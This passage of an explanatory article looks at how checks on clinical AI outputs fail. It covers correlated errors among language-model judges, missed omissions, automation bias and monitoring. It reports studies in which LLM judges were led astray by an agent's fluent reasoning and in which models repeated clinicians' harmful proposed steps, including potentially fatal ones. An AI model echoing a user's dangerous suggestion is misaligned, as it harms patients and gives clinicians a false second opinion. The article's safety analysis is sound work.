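For two checks that each miss 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*r*.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Harmful outputs that pass, of 200 | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 8 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 16 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 24 | 40% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 40 | 0% |

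When errors are rare, even a weak correlation between clinicians' errors and a model's has a large effect on how often both are wrong about the same case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and a language model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, although the correlation is only about 0.1.

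Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure this overlap on their own cases before adopting a model, and to reject the model if joint errors exceed a limit, such as 1.2 times the rate expected if the errors were independent. The audit needs many cases. At the example's error rates, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% with 20,000. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no hospital audit.

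Measuring the overlap between two automated checks is much easier, because testers can plant errors and count the ones that both miss. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents that look up results and propose orders in a test set of anonymised patient records. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors, a majority of the language-model judges caught 87%, and the two methods together caught 97%. If the two methods missed errors independently, they would together have caught about 96%, so rules and language models seem to miss quite different errors. The result may be somewhat optimistic, since Ghafouri designed both the errors and the rules.

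### Why checks miss the same errors

Several checks can miss the same error if they rely on the same faulty data. Suppose a nurse puts the 78-year-old woman's name on another patient's blood sample, so her record shows a creatinine clearance of 85 mL/min instead of 25. The AI proposes 62 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours. The dose rule uses the 85 and passes the order. The claim check passes the statement "her clearance is 85" because it matches the record. The comparison with past treatment uses patients with healthy kidneys, most of whom received this dose, and the comparison with past outcomes uses the same patients. All four checks miss the error because they depend on the same wrong number. To catch it, the software needs another source, such as yesterday's result. A rise from 25 to 85 overnight is a good reason to repeat the test.

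A check that uses the AI's explanation can also repeat the AI's mistakes. When Ghafouri gave the judges the agent's reasoning along with its actions and the record system's responses, they became worse at detecting wrongly reported values. For these errors, the difference between how often they flagged faulty work and how often they flagged correct work fell by 18 percentage points. Fluent explanations may have led the judges to accept wrong values.

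Language models often share mistakes even when different companies build them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Judges in claim verification do the same task, though these sentences were not medical. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

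*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Because their errors were correlated, the nine model judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation, however many, would raise that figure to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

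Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree on. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall. If two checks each missed 20% of harmful outputs, and their errors had the same correlation of 0.39, about 10% of harmful outputs would pass both.

Choosing models from different developers helps a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. A hospital that upgrades both its AI and its language-model judge may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them could pass the judge. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found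 signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, although it compared them on only 46 questions.

### Omissions and the NOHARM benchmark

Omissions can pass several checks at once. Suppose the AI proposes once-daily enoxaparin for the woman but doesn't mention that she should stop taking ibuprofen. The dose is right and every sentence is true, so the answer would pass both a dose rule and a claim check. Adding more checks of either kind would not catch the omission.

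Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark are omissions. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built the benchmark from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. It has 100 cases and 1,000 variants with changed details that should not affect the advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

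The current version covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did best. Recommending nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice.

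These harm rates assume that a doctor treats the AI's answer as complete. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have added without being told. The cases were outpatient questions, so the rates may not apply to a hospital ward.

Daniel Nadler, head of OpenEvidence, which makes one of the tested tools, objects that the benchmark study is not peer-reviewed and that it let systems "with perfect memories" be tested again (Lazarus, 2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*). Wu and colleagues had checked for memorisation by training two models on the published cases. Those models scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the secret ones. None of the evaluated systems showed this pattern, so memorisation is unlikely to explain high scores on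 the secret cases.

Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which language-model judges of AI-written notes detected added or altered content but did little better than guessing on omissions. A more promising way to catch omissions is to start the check from the patient instead of the output. For example, a rule could find every patient on treatment-dose enoxaparin who also takes ibuprofen and check whether the AI's answer mentions it. Someone still has to write each rule, which is practical for a few dozen dangerous omissions but not for everything a good consultation should include.

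A second AI can add missing advice too. Wu and colleagues tested teams in which one model reviewed another's answer or combined several answers. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from a single company reviewing their own work, which may be because their errors overlap less. But the final reviewer had to be a strong model, and some combinations did no better than the best model alone.

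### Conflicting protocols, rare patients and old references

A protocol usually covers one condition, but many patients have several. Suppose the woman with the clot also has a bleeding stomach ulcer. The clot protocol calls for a drug that hinders clotting, and the ulcer protocol calls for stopping such drugs. If the software holds only the clot protocol, it will pass an enoxaparin order that could kill her. If it holds both, it will flag the order under the ulcer protocol and the lack of an order under the clot protocol, so nothing the AI recommends will pass. Her doctors have to weigh how recent the clot is against how heavily she is bleeding. They may choose something that neither protocol mentions, such as a filter in the main vein to stop the clot from reaching her lungs.

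A hospital with 40 protocols has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three, far too many for clinicians to review in advance. Most of these combinations will never matter. The software can find the ones that do in the same way as clashes between national and local rules, by running all the rules on past patients' records and listing the patients for whom every option breaks a rule. Clinicians can then agree on which protocol takes precedence in the common conflicts. For the others, the check should show both protocols and send the case to a doctor, because showing only the stricter rule would hide the risk of following it.

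Patients with rare diseases are difficult for several checks at once, because they may have no protocol, few comparable patients in the records and little data to test a predicted risk. Suppose a fifth of an AI's harmful outputs concern these patients, and each of two checks misses 60% of those errors and 10% of the rest, or 20% overall. If the two checks' misses are independent within each group, both checks miss 36% of the errors for patients with rare diseases and 1% of the others, or 8% overall. That is twice the 4% expected if the misses were independent across all errors, and 90% of the errors that pass both checks concern patients with rare diseases.

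Clinicians may also miss errors that pass the checks. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced this improvement. It therefore makes sense to send AI outputs for patients with rare diseases to a specialist, even when no check has flagged a problem.

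Several checks can also go out of date at once. If a drug's label gains a new warning, the dose rule, the passages the AI retrieves and the record of past treatment will all still reflect the old advice, and their agreement may look reassuring. The hospital therefore needs someone to watch for new warnings from regulators and hold AI recommendations for an affected drug until its rules are up to date.

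### Good recommendations lost to the checks

Every new check can also stop sound recommendations. If five checks each flag 5% of sound outputs independently, together they flag 23%. Sound recommendations that are ahead of the protocol are especially at risk. If a check blocks one, the doctor never learns that the AI suggested it, the patient gets the usual treatment, and nobody files a report.

Software that learns from doctors' decisions can make this loss permanent. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that correctly recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that keeps patients with heart failure out of hospital, but 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject the advice because they have never started the drug themselves. A system that treats each rejection as evidence against the drug would stop recommending it instead of giving the clinicians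 the help they need to prescribe it. The authors work for a company that developed the paper's framework, and they have not yet published its validation.

To find such losses, a hospital has to review blocked and held outputs as well as those that passed. If the review shows that doctors often ordered the same treatment anyway, the rule is probably too strict. The review can't find cases in which a better treatment was new to everyone, so holding an output is safer than blocking it when the protocol rests on weak evidence.

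### What intensive care doctors stopped

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured how many unsafe recommendations doctors stop. They built a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote all the AI's recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor. They then saw the AI's doses and could revise their own. Finally, the researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

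The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion raises the first figure to 92%, assuming the senior doctor would reject the advice. The study's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, but the 29% doesn't include such requests.

Doctors would probably catch even fewer than 83% of unsafe doses in ordinary care. The unsafe doses in the study were extreme, which Festor and colleagues say may have inflated the figure. The doctors also had no time pressure and no other patients waiting, and the researchers asked them directly about stopping each recommendation. A simple dose limit would catch many extreme doses before a doctor saw them. The remaining errors would be less obvious, and doctors would probably catch a smaller share of them.

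The 29% also matters because, if one recommendation in 50 were harmful, only about one in 18 of the recommendations that such doctors stopped would be harmful. Sepsis has no agreed best dose, and the doctors' own initial doses varied widely, so they were not necessarily careless. An AI meant to improve on usual care will sometimes recommend unusual doses, and the doctor has to decide whether each is an improvement or a mistake. Festor and colleagues gave the doctors explanations of the advice, but eye-tracking of 19 doctors showed that when the advice was unsafe, they paid no extra attention to the explanations and did not look back more at the chart or the monitor.

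The nurse tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Junior doctors also asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a hospital that gives junior doctors such a tool should make sure a senior colleague is available.

### When the AI repeats the clinician's mistake

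In the simulation, the AI's advice did not depend on what the doctor thought, but in practice doctors often tell a language model their suspected diagnosis before asking for its opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the answer. The researchers gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight models, first alone and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps. They instructed the models to do their own analysis.

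When the clinician's list came from an expert and contained the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, though some of this gain probably came from copying the list. When the list was misleading and omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

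The misleading lists also contained next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose, and clinicians rated the harm each step could do. The models often repeated these steps in their own advice.

| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

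The columns show the share of harmful steps the models repeated at each level of possible harm. The percentages in the last column are consistent with only 27 potentially fatal steps, so small differences there mean little. The newer models did much better than GPT-4o, but GPT-5 still repeated about a quarter of the potentially fatal steps.

A doctor who proposes a harmful step and then reads it in the AI's answer may think she has a second opinion. The error will be hard for her to catch because it began as her own. Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the clinician was unsure partly helped. So did running the model 20 times and keeping only the harmful steps that it repeated in more than half of the runs, which cut the average for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Filtering whole answers this way could also remove useful steps that the model suggests only occasionally.

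It would be simpler to keep the clinician's opinion out of the AI's input. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, or work in parallel with it. If the software also hides that judgement from the AI, the two opinions stay separate, so a disagreement is a useful warning, and an independent second clinician can then resolve the disagreement.

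### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, even when other information contradicts it. It can affect even clinicians who know that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

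Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, its scores on the flawed ones would have been about 28 points lower. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

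*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell below its starting level when the AI was wrong. The review also reports that people defer more to software when its advice is harder to verify, and that explanations don't consistently help.

Experience gives some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

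| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These results look far worse than the 83% in the intensive care simulation, but a plausible wrong mammogram rating is much harder to recognise than an extreme drug dose. Errors that pass several checks are more likely to resemble the wrong ratings than the extreme doses.

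### Whether a "checked" label makes clinicians less careful

A hospital that checks AI outputs may want to label the ones that pass. The label could save doctors time on correct outputs, but it could also lead them to accept wrong ones they would otherwise have questioned. Suppose that, with no check or label, doctors catch 60% of wrong outputs and the other 40% reach patients. If a check catches half of all wrong outputs, but doctors catch only 20% of the wrong ones labeled "checked", then 40% of wrong outputs still reach patients.

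*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a similar signal. The researchers gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The light reflected the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

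This is encouraging for warnings but doesn't settle the question about labels. The 7.6 points are the average effect of the whole package, so they don't show how physicians responded when wrong advice got a green light. That could happen if all three models made the same error. In an earlier experiment, clinicians who saw the message "the model defers to you" withheld needed treatment more often, so even a neutral message can affect care in unexpected ways.

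A hospital could test its own label by giving clinicians the same wrong outputs in a simulation, with and without the label, and counting how many they correct. Until then, a label that states exactly what the software compared, such as "dose checked against today's creatinine; interactions not checked", seems safer than a general tick, which suggests that someone has also looked for omissions.

### Monitoring in use

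The override rate is the easiest thing to count once a check is in use. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Clinicians override alerts for different reasons, so these figures don't show how many alerts were wrong. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for overriding AI recommendations, which can also explain why a doctor dismisses a flag. The last column lists what a hospital could do.

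| Reason | Example from Singh and colleagues | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient says he doesn't take his tablets, but the record doesn't show it | Add the information to the record and the check |
| Clinical judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | Have a specialist review the rule |
| Workflow | The doctor has no time to counsel the patient today | Keep the rule and schedule the task |
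| Local protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Add the local protocol |
| Lack of experience | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug | Offer training or a senior opinion |

A high acceptance rate can also be a bad sign. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, so her acceptances provide almost no evidence about whether the AI is right.

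Reviewing a random sample of the outputs that passed gives better evidence. Reviewers can count the wrong outputs and look up what the clinician did with each. If they find 20 wrong outputs in six months and clinicians corrected 12 before acting, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. A clear fall in that rate over several years could mean that staff have come to rely too much on the AI. Amoei and colleagues likewise recommend tracking how often the clinician and the model are wrong together, since a new version of the model can make fewer errors overall but more of the ones that clinicians miss.

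Harm reports add cases that samples are too small to find, but staff report only what they recognise. Bleeding in a 78-year-old on enoxaparin looks like a known complication, so her doctor may not suspect the dose. The hospital can instead list every patient who had a serious bleed and check whether an AI output influenced the treatment. To do this, it needs a log of the output, the version of the AI, the result of each check and the clinician's final order.

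The hospital should decide before launch what will make it switch the system off. The trigger could be a single death or severe injury that a wrong output probably caused, or a set number of errors in the monthly sample. Suppose reviewers examine 400 passed outputs a month and normally find four errors, a rate of 1%. If the hospital pauses the system whenever they find ten or more, chance alone will cause a pause in just under 1% of months. If the error rate rises to 3%, reviewers will find at least ten errors in about three months out of four. If it rises to 2%, they will do so in little more than one month in four, so they should also add up the results over several months.

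Someone must have the authority to act on the trigger at any hour. Amoei and colleagues propose naming the people who can pause the tool and requiring them to order a new audit after any important version change or safety signal. The plan must also cover failures of the checks themselves, such as a kidney rule that stops receiving creatinine results at night. The software should then alert the ward, or doctors will keep assuming someone has checked the doses.
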